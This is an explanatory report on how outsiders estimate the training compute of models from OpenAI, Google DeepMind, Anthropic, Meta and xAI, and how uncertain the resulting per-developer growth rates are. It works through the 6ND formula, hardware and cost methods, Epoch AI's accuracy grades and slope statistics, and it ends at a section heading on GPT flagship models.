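# Estimating the growth of training compute at individual AI developers from sparse data

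## What is a developer's training-compute trend, and why is it hard to measure?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer's training-compute trend is the rate at which this total grows across its successive large models. Researchers usually state it as a factor per year. At 5x a year, a developer's largest models take five times the compute of those it released a year earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) rarely publish the totals, so outsiders estimate the compute of individual models from the available evidence, and then estimate the growth rate from those estimates.

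Regulators, forecasters and analysts of competition can all use the growth rate of a single company's training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company whose largest model took 10²⁴ FLOP will reach it in about 17 months if its training compute grows 5x a year, or about 25 months at 3x. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* divides the world's projected stock of AI computing power among individual companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, doubts that ideas leaking from the leaders can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Whether a follower will face such a gap in three years depends on both companies' growth rates.

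### One run, a year's total and capacity

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a single model. Epoch AI's figures include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it for use. They exclude experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

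Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would take about 340 years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required.

Compute capacity is the total processing power a developer has available at a given date for research, training and serving users. Developers use different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses peak speeds, and real workloads run slower.

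Capacity, a year's total and the largest single run can grow at quite different rates, and OpenAI in 2025 is an example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's capacity at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so it roughly quadrupled each year. The largest run did not grow with capacity. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

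The compute a developer uses for all its research and training in a year can follow a different trend from both its largest run and its total capacity. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. They add that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final run alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was split about equally between R&D and inference (running finished models for users) in 2025, whereas R&D had taken a larger share in 2024. During 2025, OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold and its largest run shrank. If R&D's share in 2024 was two thirds, a figure chosen here only for illustration, its R&D capacity grew 3.4-fold.

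Training compute can also grow faster than the hardware it runs on, because training runs can get longer. A run's compute is the number of chips times their working speed times the duration, and Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020.

### The log-linear equation

Growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line once compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the standard model is

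$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

where *C* is the training compute of a model in FLOP, *t* its release date in years, *a* the level at the starting date and *b* the slope. The slope is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power *b*, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ *b*. For growth of 5x a year, *b* is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or about 5.2 months.

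| Growth per year | Slope *b* (orders of magnitude per year) | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 32x |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 243x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,024x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125x |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,776x |

Errors in training-compute estimates are multiplicative. If an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is accurate to within a factor of 3, the true value lies between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that is symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by their expected accuracy. "Confident" entries should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within 10 and "Speculative" ones within 30, in either direction. Intervals for growth rates can be wider than they look because differences compound. From the same starting point, compute that grows 6x a year will be 7.6 times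 as large after five years as compute that grows 4x a year.

### The aggregate trend

The best-known trend of this kind is for the industry as a whole. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers models that ranked among the top five by training compute. Their trend has risen about 10,000-fold over the period, equivalent to 5.7 years of growth at 5x a year. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run.

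The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models are included. An Epoch AI regression on 428 notable models of all kinds since 2010 gives 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x (the accompanying headline gives 4.4x). A May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found 9.5x a year for all notable language models since June 2017, but 5.0x for the ten largest after mid-2020. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small and grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

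The industry's growth rate can also differ from any one company's. The frontier trend follows the largest models from whichever developers are ahead at the time. In Epoch AI's table, the record for a single run passes from OpenAI (GPT-3, 2020) to AI21 Labs and then Google in 2021, back to OpenAI with GPT-4, to Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.0 Ultra at the end of 2023, and to xAI in 2025. Anthropic and Meta never hold it in those years. A company that starts late and catches up has to grow faster than the frontier, and one that falls out of the top five has grown more slowly, so a steady 5x for the group is compatible with a wide range of individual rates. The narrow interval around the group's rate shows how precisely that rate is estimated, not how much companies differ from one another. When Epoch AI fitted OpenAI's top models alone in 2024, the interval ran from 3x to 10x.

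### How many data points there are

The database has 3,731 models, and Epoch AI has training-compute figures for 1,429 of them (38%). The usable record for the large developers is far shorter. The counts below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models, whose latest entry dates from September 2025. The last column uses a mid-2025 list in which Epoch AI explained why it believed each of 33 models was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

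| Developer | Dated estimates | Latest flagship with an estimate | Basis for models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 since 2020 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Hardware and training time for GPT-4; benchmark scores for three models; no number for four |
| Google DeepMind | 3 Gemini models, besides dozens of earlier or smaller Google systems | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Benchmark scores, with some hardware details; no number for four |
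| Anthropic | 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Benchmark scores, remarks on cost, comparison with earlier models |
| Meta | 10 Llama models | Llama 4 Behemoth (preview), April 2025 | Model size and amount of training data |
| xAI | 4 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Hardware, training time and company statements |

Only five of OpenAI's sixteen models substantially increased the compute of its largest training run over five years: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Eight of the others used less compute than a model OpenAI had already released. These include the speech recogniser Whisper and gpt-oss-20b, which used nearly 400 times less compute than GPT-4.5. The remaining three exceeded the previous record by less than a tenth. One of them, InstructGPT, is GPT-3 with further training.

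Few of the training-compute estimates can be traced to information from the developers. The five companies account for 23 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and 15 of those 23 have compute estimates. Two estimates for Meta models are based on model size and the quantity of training data, and two for xAI models are based on the company's hardware, training times and public statements. Most of the other eleven are inferred from benchmark scores (results on standard tests), comments about cost or comparisons with other models.

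The data are also sparser for recent years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models, whose weights the developer does not release, are limited after early 2025. The most recent part of a dashboard updated in November 2026 may therefore be based on very little evidence about the leading companies.

### Few points, shared errors and chosen figures

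The cost of having few points is easy to calculate. For a least-squares line, the standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where *s* is the typical error of a single point on the log scale, *tᵢ* the release date of each model and *t̄* the average date. Anthropic's four estimates run from July 2023 to February 2025, and for those dates the denominator is 1.17 years. Suppose that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so that *s* is 0.30. The standard error is then 0.26, and a 90% interval extends a factor of 2.6 either side of the central rate. A fitted rate of 5x a year would be compatible with anything from 1.9x to 13x. Spreading the same four models over twice the time would narrow the range to between 3.1x and 8.1x; getting the same improvement from numbers alone would take sixteen models.

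With so few data points, revising a single one can change the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores, while Epoch AI's table of notable models lists 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure implies that training compute grew 1.8x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the higher one implies 3.2x a year.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, and many are not. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so any mistake in Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate also affects its estimate for Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it in turn places near GPT-4. When a developer does not report which chips it used, Epoch AI may assume them based on the developer and the year, and a wrong assumption about one generation of Google's chips would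 affect every estimate that relies on it.

An error that multiplies all of a developer's figures by the same factor shifts *a* but doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, while errors that change with time do affect it. For example, newer models tend to get better benchmark scores from the same compute. Epoch AI declined to infer Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its benchmark results because the estimate would probably have been too high. Analysts who applied this method to successively newer models without correcting for the improvement would overstate the growth.

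Finally, developers decide which figures outsiders see. Epoch AI says that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time, in terms of electrical power, and that the main figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Such gaps would do little harm if they were random, but a company might announce a run because it is its largest yet and not disclose a successor that used less compute. A line fitted to its published figures would then overstate its growth, even if every figure were correct.

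## How is the training compute of a single model estimated?

Each point on a developer's trend line is an estimate for one model, and the method depends on what the developer has published. If the developer gives the model's size and the amount of training data, analysts can count the operations directly. If it gives the number of chips and the training time, they can calculate how much arithmetic the hardware performed. Otherwise they have to infer the compute from training cost or test scores. In *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, Epoch AI prefers operation counts to hardware estimates, which usually need an assumption about how fast the chips ran.

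### Counting operations

For most language models the count takes one line:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6*N* per token. If the developer trains on the same text several times, each pass adds to *D*.

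Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a dozen small open models. Qwen3-8B and one of the Llama models both have 8 billion parameters, but Alibaba trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion, so Qwen took 2.4 times as much compute.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so *N* should be the number active for one token. For example, DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all of them, 18 times as much.

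Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the best large example to work through because Meta published nearly everything. It is a dense model, so every parameter is active. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) = 3.79 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

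Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The agreement is weak evidence, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

A better check is to add up the operations layer by layer. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), a recipe for testing hardware on this model, counts 2.65 × 10¹² operations per token this way, compared with 2.43 × 10¹² from 6*N*. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that makes 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% more than 6*ND* gives. Nearly all the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its sequence. The number of operations in that step depends on sequence length, which 6*ND* leaves out.

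Longer sequences widen the gap. Towards the end of pretraining, Meta raised the sequence length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using about 800 billion tokens in the process. If all of those tokens had been in full-length sequences, attention would have added about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by NVIDIA's formula, or 7% of the total. Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages, so attention actually added less. For a dense model with a published size and token count, the estimate is typically off by about a tenth. The method fails when the developer publishes neither number, as with nearly all the recent flagship models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

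### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

$$C = n \times t \times p \times u$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *t* the training time in seconds, *p* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and *u* the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach on the model's arithmetic. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI illustrates the method with iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT. OpenAI disclosed that training it took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

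For Llama 3.1 405B the only missing quantity is the utilisation, and the operation count makes it possible to solve for it. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, half the 8-bit speed behind the H100-equivalent unit. At peak speed the chips would have performed

$$(3.084 \times 10^{7}) \times 3600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) = 1.10 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

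and 3.79 × 10²⁵ is 34.5% of that.

Meta reports higher utilisation, between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training. Those figures describe the chips while the run is going, whereas the chip-hours presumably include interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them caused by faulty hardware, and useful training for just over 90% of the elapsed time. At 41% utilisation for 90% of the time, the average would be 37%. The rest of the discrepancy may come from how operations are counted. Including attention, as NVIDIA does, raises the implied utilisation from 34.5% to 37.7%.

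An outsider rarely has inputs this good. The table below shows how the estimate for this model would change under some plausible assumptions and mistakes. Unless a row gives another figure, the inputs are 30.84 million hours and the 16-bit peak.

| Assumption | Estimate (FLOP) | Relative to 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.87x |
| Utilisation of 40% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x |
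| Utilisation of 50% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4x |
| 40%, with the hours for all three Llama 3.1 models (39.3 million) | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x |
| 40%, as if all 24,576 chips in Meta's cluster had taken part instead of 16,384 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7x |
| 40%, with the 8-bit peak speed | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3x |

Utilisation causes the smallest of these errors. Epoch AI's documentation gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs, and Llama 3.1 falls within it. But Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining in the Epoch AI study of R&D spending. The midpoints differ by a factor of 1.6, so estimates from different Epoch AI projects may not be comparable without adjustment.

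The number format can affect estimates of growth as well as estimates for a single model. In NVIDIA's tests on 576 H100s, training this model with 8-bit numbers was 1.6 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, rather than twice as fast, because utilisation fell from 55% to 44%. If a developer switched to 8-bit numbers between two models a year apart and an analyst missed the change, true growth of 4x would look like 2.5x.

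For the most important closed models, even the number of chips and the training time are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 uses secondhand reports of both. Errors in the two multiply, so if the chip count and the training time are each 1.5 times too high, the compute estimate is 2.25 times too high.

### Working from cost

Developers sometimes reveal what a model cost to train. Dividing that cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into training compute. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI used the known training cost and the rates of the cloud provider Scaleway to estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

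Estimating compute from cost involves the same uncertainty about utilisation, plus uncertainty about prices. Denain and Wu convert in the opposite direction, from FLOP to dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and the 16-bit peak speed of a Hopper-generation Nvidia chip. Under their assumptions, a dollar buys between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a model that cost $30 million would have taken between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

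The reported cost is often vague too. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. At Denain and Wu's rates, the central estimate implies a cost of at least $41 million, which is possible but towards the upper end of what most people would mean by "a few tens of millions". It's also unclear whether such a figure includes experiments before the final training run. Because computing gets cheaper over time, an analyst who applies one price to models from different years will understate the growth in compute.

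### Epoch AI's grades as standard deviations

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute has defined its three accuracy grades as 90% intervals since June 2024, and the latest revision of the documentation dates from July 2025. A trend model needs a standard deviation for each point, and the conversion is short. If errors in log compute follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so a grade with a 90% interval of a factor of *k* either way has

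$$\sigma = \frac{\log_{10} k}{1.645}$$

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case | *σ* (orders of magnitude) | One *σ* as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | The developer reports the total, or every hardware detail except utilisation | 0.29 | 2.0x |
| Likely | 10x either way | The number format is unknown as well | 0.61 | 4.1x |
| Speculative | 31x either way | Chips and training time are known only as plausible ranges | 0.91 | 8.1x |

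The factor-of-two error in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's four models therefore corresponds to the Confident grade. If those estimates are graded only Likely, the 90% interval around a fitted rate of 5x a year widens from 1.9x–13x to 0.7x–36x. The wider interval includes rates below 1x, which would mean Anthropic's training compute was shrinking.

Analysts can also use the grades to weight the points. Models scatter around a developer's trend line even when their compute is known exactly, because companies release models of different sizes. If that scatter has a standard deviation *ω*, the appropriate weight for a point is 1/(*σ*² + *ω*²). With an illustrative *ω* of 0.3, a Confident estimate gets 2.6 times the weight of a Likely one and 5.2 times the weight of a Speculative one.

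The grades are coarse. Each describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so a model with well-known compute but an uncertain dataset size gets a poor grade. A Confident estimate can also be accurate to much better than a factor of 3. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula and NVIDIA's full count differ by only 0.04 orders of magnitude, so giving the model a *σ* of 0.29 would waste much of the information it provides. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labels it "low-precision", one step better than "speculative". If "low-precision" corresponds to the Likely grade, the choice between the two grades changes *σ*² by a factor of 2.2, and any trend for OpenAI depends heavily on this model.

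### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When Epoch AI has neither a model's size nor any hardware details, it can estimate the training compute from the model's scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because a more efficient model gets a higher score from the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

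To test the procedure, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third too low. When Epoch AI left out the entire Llama 3 family, the estimate for the same model was 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth too high. Some errors were much larger. The estimate was 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2 and 3.2 times for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Of the seven individual results that Epoch AI lists, five were too high.

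The test can only use models with known compute, and those in the list are all open-weight, whereas the procedure is meant for closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Epoch AI thought the closed models were probably more efficient than the Llama 3 series. If a closed model is twice as efficient as the models behind the curve, its compute estimate will be twice the true value, and no test on open models will reveal the error.

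Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they work through a problem at length before answering, and this extra computation raises their scores without any increase in training compute. Epoch AI also warns against using the inferred figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

### How much efficiency varies between models

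The method assumes that models with equal scores took roughly equal compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far this is from true. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

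In this equation, *yᵢ* is a model's score corrected for guessing, and *Cᵢ* is its training compute from the 6*ND* formula. *δₜ* captures progress shared by all developers, with a separate value for each of three periods, and *νⱼ* captures any lasting advantage of the developer. *εᵢ* is the remainder specific to the individual model. Mertens and colleagues found a *βc* of 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Dividing any of the other terms by *βc* converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. For instance, a developer with a *νⱼ* of 0.79 gets the same scores as the reference group with a tenth of the compute.

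Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample, and 47% was not explained by compute, period or developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The benchmark method works in the opposite direction, estimating compute from scores, and the unexplained differences are large in that direction.

Mertens and colleagues report that some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. This figure comes from the coefficients for Microsoft and Nvidia, which are measured against a reference group of small developers. The coefficients for the five companies in this report imply that, relative to the same group, Meta is 4.8 times as efficient, Google 6.2, Anthropic 8.7, OpenAI 10 and xAI 13. This is a much narrower range, with the highest estimate 2.8 times the lowest. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic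 and xAI are so imprecise that none differs significantly from the reference group.

A lasting advantage of this kind would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, because it multiplies all of a developer's estimates by the same factor.

Differences between one company's own models affect the slope. After controlling for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If two models at those percentiles were equally far from the middle on a log scale, and each took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as Llama 3.1 405B did, estimating their compute from their scores would give 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the more efficient model and 5.9 × 10²⁴ for the less efficient one.

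If efficiency follows a normal distribution on the log scale, a 41-fold gap between the percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, about the same as Epoch AI's Likely grade. If growth were inferred from two models released two years apart, its 90% interval would extend a factor of 5.4 a year in either direction, so true growth of 4x a year could appear as 0.7x to 22x. On a harder mathematics benchmark, MATH Level 5, the gap between the percentiles was 186-fold, roughly matching the Speculative grade.

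These figures probably exaggerate the error in Epoch AI's estimates. Mertens and colleagues used one benchmark at a time, while a median over several should cancel some of the differences that arise when developers prepare a model for a particular test. Epoch AI's average error of 2.2x implies a standard deviation of about 0.43, well below 0.63. Part of the 41-fold gap must also come from mistakes in the compute figures, since any such mistake looks like a difference in efficiency.

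Some of those figures are doubtful. For 16 models, including large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues relied on parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. These put GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (4 × 10²⁷), 19 times the higher of Epoch AI's two figures and 62 times the lower. The paper's finding that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold depends on this one model. With Epoch AI's higher figure, the growth would be about 260-fold. The paper lists DeepSeek V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. That may help explain why DeepSeek comes out as the least efficient of the ten named developers. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures, they again found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, though DeepSeek V3 became the top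 model.

Shared progress in efficiency can greatly inflate an estimated growth rate. Mertens and colleagues found that reaching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in their last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, than in their first, which ended in September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency improved about 3.5x a year. An analyst who used one fixed curve throughout to convert scores to compute would estimate growth of 14x a year when the true rate was 4x.

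The analyst could in principle divide out the improvement, but its size is uncertain. A regression restricted to 122 models from major developers implies a 2.2-fold improvement over the same period. Using only the larger half of those models, which most resemble the flagships, implies a 51-fold improvement. Growth rates corrected with these two figures would differ by a factor of about 7 a year. Epoch AI avoids the bias by leaving out later models, but therefore has no estimate for them.

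Compute is also harder to estimate for strong models because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a rise in score from 50% to 51% is equivalent to 12% more compute, while a rise from 95% to 96% is equivalent to about double the compute. A small quirk in a recent flagship model's score can therefore double its compute estimate.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reused models

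All these methods work best when pretraining accounts for nearly all of a model's training compute. That was a safe assumption for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is less safe for models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and further training favours those that scored well.

Much of the work in RL is generating text, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for it. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, built from Llama 3.1 405B, used about 140,000 H100-hours for its reasoning training, or roughly 10²³ FLOP according to a 2025 news report in The Decoder on an Epoch AI analysis. That implies a utilisation of 20%. At 5%, the same hours would amount to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Analysts therefore cannot estimate FLOP well from chip-hours unless they know how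 a developer divided the hours between pretraining and RL.

Counting operations has the opposite weakness, because it misses the compute used to generate answers that the developer then discarded. Even in the modest fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers for each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes 6*N*. If the answers are of similar length and the generating model is the same size, generating the answers takes between 3 and 10 times as much compute as training on the chosen one. A count of 6*ND* on the final dataset would include only the training.

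Training compute can also be defined to include or exclude the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP for its reasoning phase, but that phase relied heavily on text from other AI systems, and the total excludes the compute used to train and run them. Meta likewise used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models, so the totals for the smaller models understate the compute that contributed to their abilities. Developers also disagree about what counts as reasoning training, with some including fine-tuning on worked examples along with RL.

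Reasoning training added little to the total compute of the largest models in 2025. Reasoning phases typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ in total. Epoch AI includes the compute of any earlier model that a model builds on in its total. Llama-Nemotron Ultra builds on Llama 3.1 405B, and its reasoning phase adds only about 0.3% to the earlier model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

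The same rule can hide rapid growth once RL becomes large. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL. A year later, it starts from the same pretrained model and uses ten times as much compute for RL. The total rises only 1.8x, from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though RL was the only training the developer did that year. Adding the two models' totals would count the pretraining twice.

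Outsiders often don't know which earlier model a new one builds on. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and its successor o3, each started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but it gives no compute figure for either, so neither adds a data point to its trend.

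## What growth rates result from fitting each developer separately?

The best-known growth rates for individual developers come from the May 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI also estimated the trend for the whole field. For each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, Epoch AI kept the models that ranked among the company's ten largest at some point and fitted a straight line to log compute against release date. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the models with replacement, refitting the line and measuring the spread of the slopes.

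| Developer | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta AI | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The first two are 90% intervals. Epoch AI labels Meta's interval 90% in the text but 80% in its summary table. The discrepancy matters little, because if 80% is correct, the 90% interval would run from about 4.3x to 11x.

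Epoch AI suggested on this basis that the field's growth rate of 5x a year might also apply to individual companies. The results are consistent with that, since even the clearest difference, between Meta and Google DeepMind, is about 1.4 standard errors. But they are also consistent with large differences in growth rates. If two companies started with the same training compute and one grew 10.2x a year while the other grew 2.5x, the first would have more than 1,000 times as much as the second after five years.

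Epoch AI left Anthropic out of its analysis because the company was newer and had released fewer models. In Epoch AI's later table of notable models, the only Anthropic models that predate the analysis are Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. A line through their training compute rises 8.8x a year, but a line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate the error in that rate.

### What determines the precision of a slope

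The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the models' log compute, *yᵢ*:

$$\hat b = \sum_i w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

If the values have independent errors with standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the sum is *σ*² times the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights add up to 1/Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)², so the standard error is *σ*/√Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)², the formula applied earlier to Anthropic's four models.

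For *n* models evenly spaced over *T* years, the sum under the root is

$$\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2 = \frac{T^2\,n(n+1)}{12\,(n-1)}$$

With more than a few models, the standard error is therefore roughly 3.5*σ*/(*T*√*n*). Doubling the period halves the error, while doubling the number of models reduces it by only about 30%. The table shows the 90% interval around a fitted rate of 5x a year when *σ* is 0.5 orders of magnitude, which is close to the scatter of OpenAI's record-setting models around their trend.

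| Period covered | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5x–17x | 2.0x–13x | 2.5x–10x |
| 5 years | 3.1x–8.1x | 3.4x–7.3x | 3.8x–6.6x |
| 8 years | 3.7x–6.7x | 4.0x–6.3x | 4.2x–6.0x |

Five models over eight years are about as informative as twenty over five.

The fitted slope depends most on the first and last models and very little on those in the middle. The five models that substantially raised OpenAI's record after 2019 (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) give a slope of 3.8x a year. The slope would be 4.3x if GPT-4.5 took twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and 3.3x if GPT-3 did. Doubling GPT-4's figure would raise the line but barely change its slope, because GPT-4 was released within days of the models' average release date. But the large uncertainty about GPT-4 would affect the slope of a line that ended with it. Using Epoch AI's lower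 estimate for GPT-4.5, which is based on benchmark scores, reduces the slope to 3.2x.

### The five flagship GPT models

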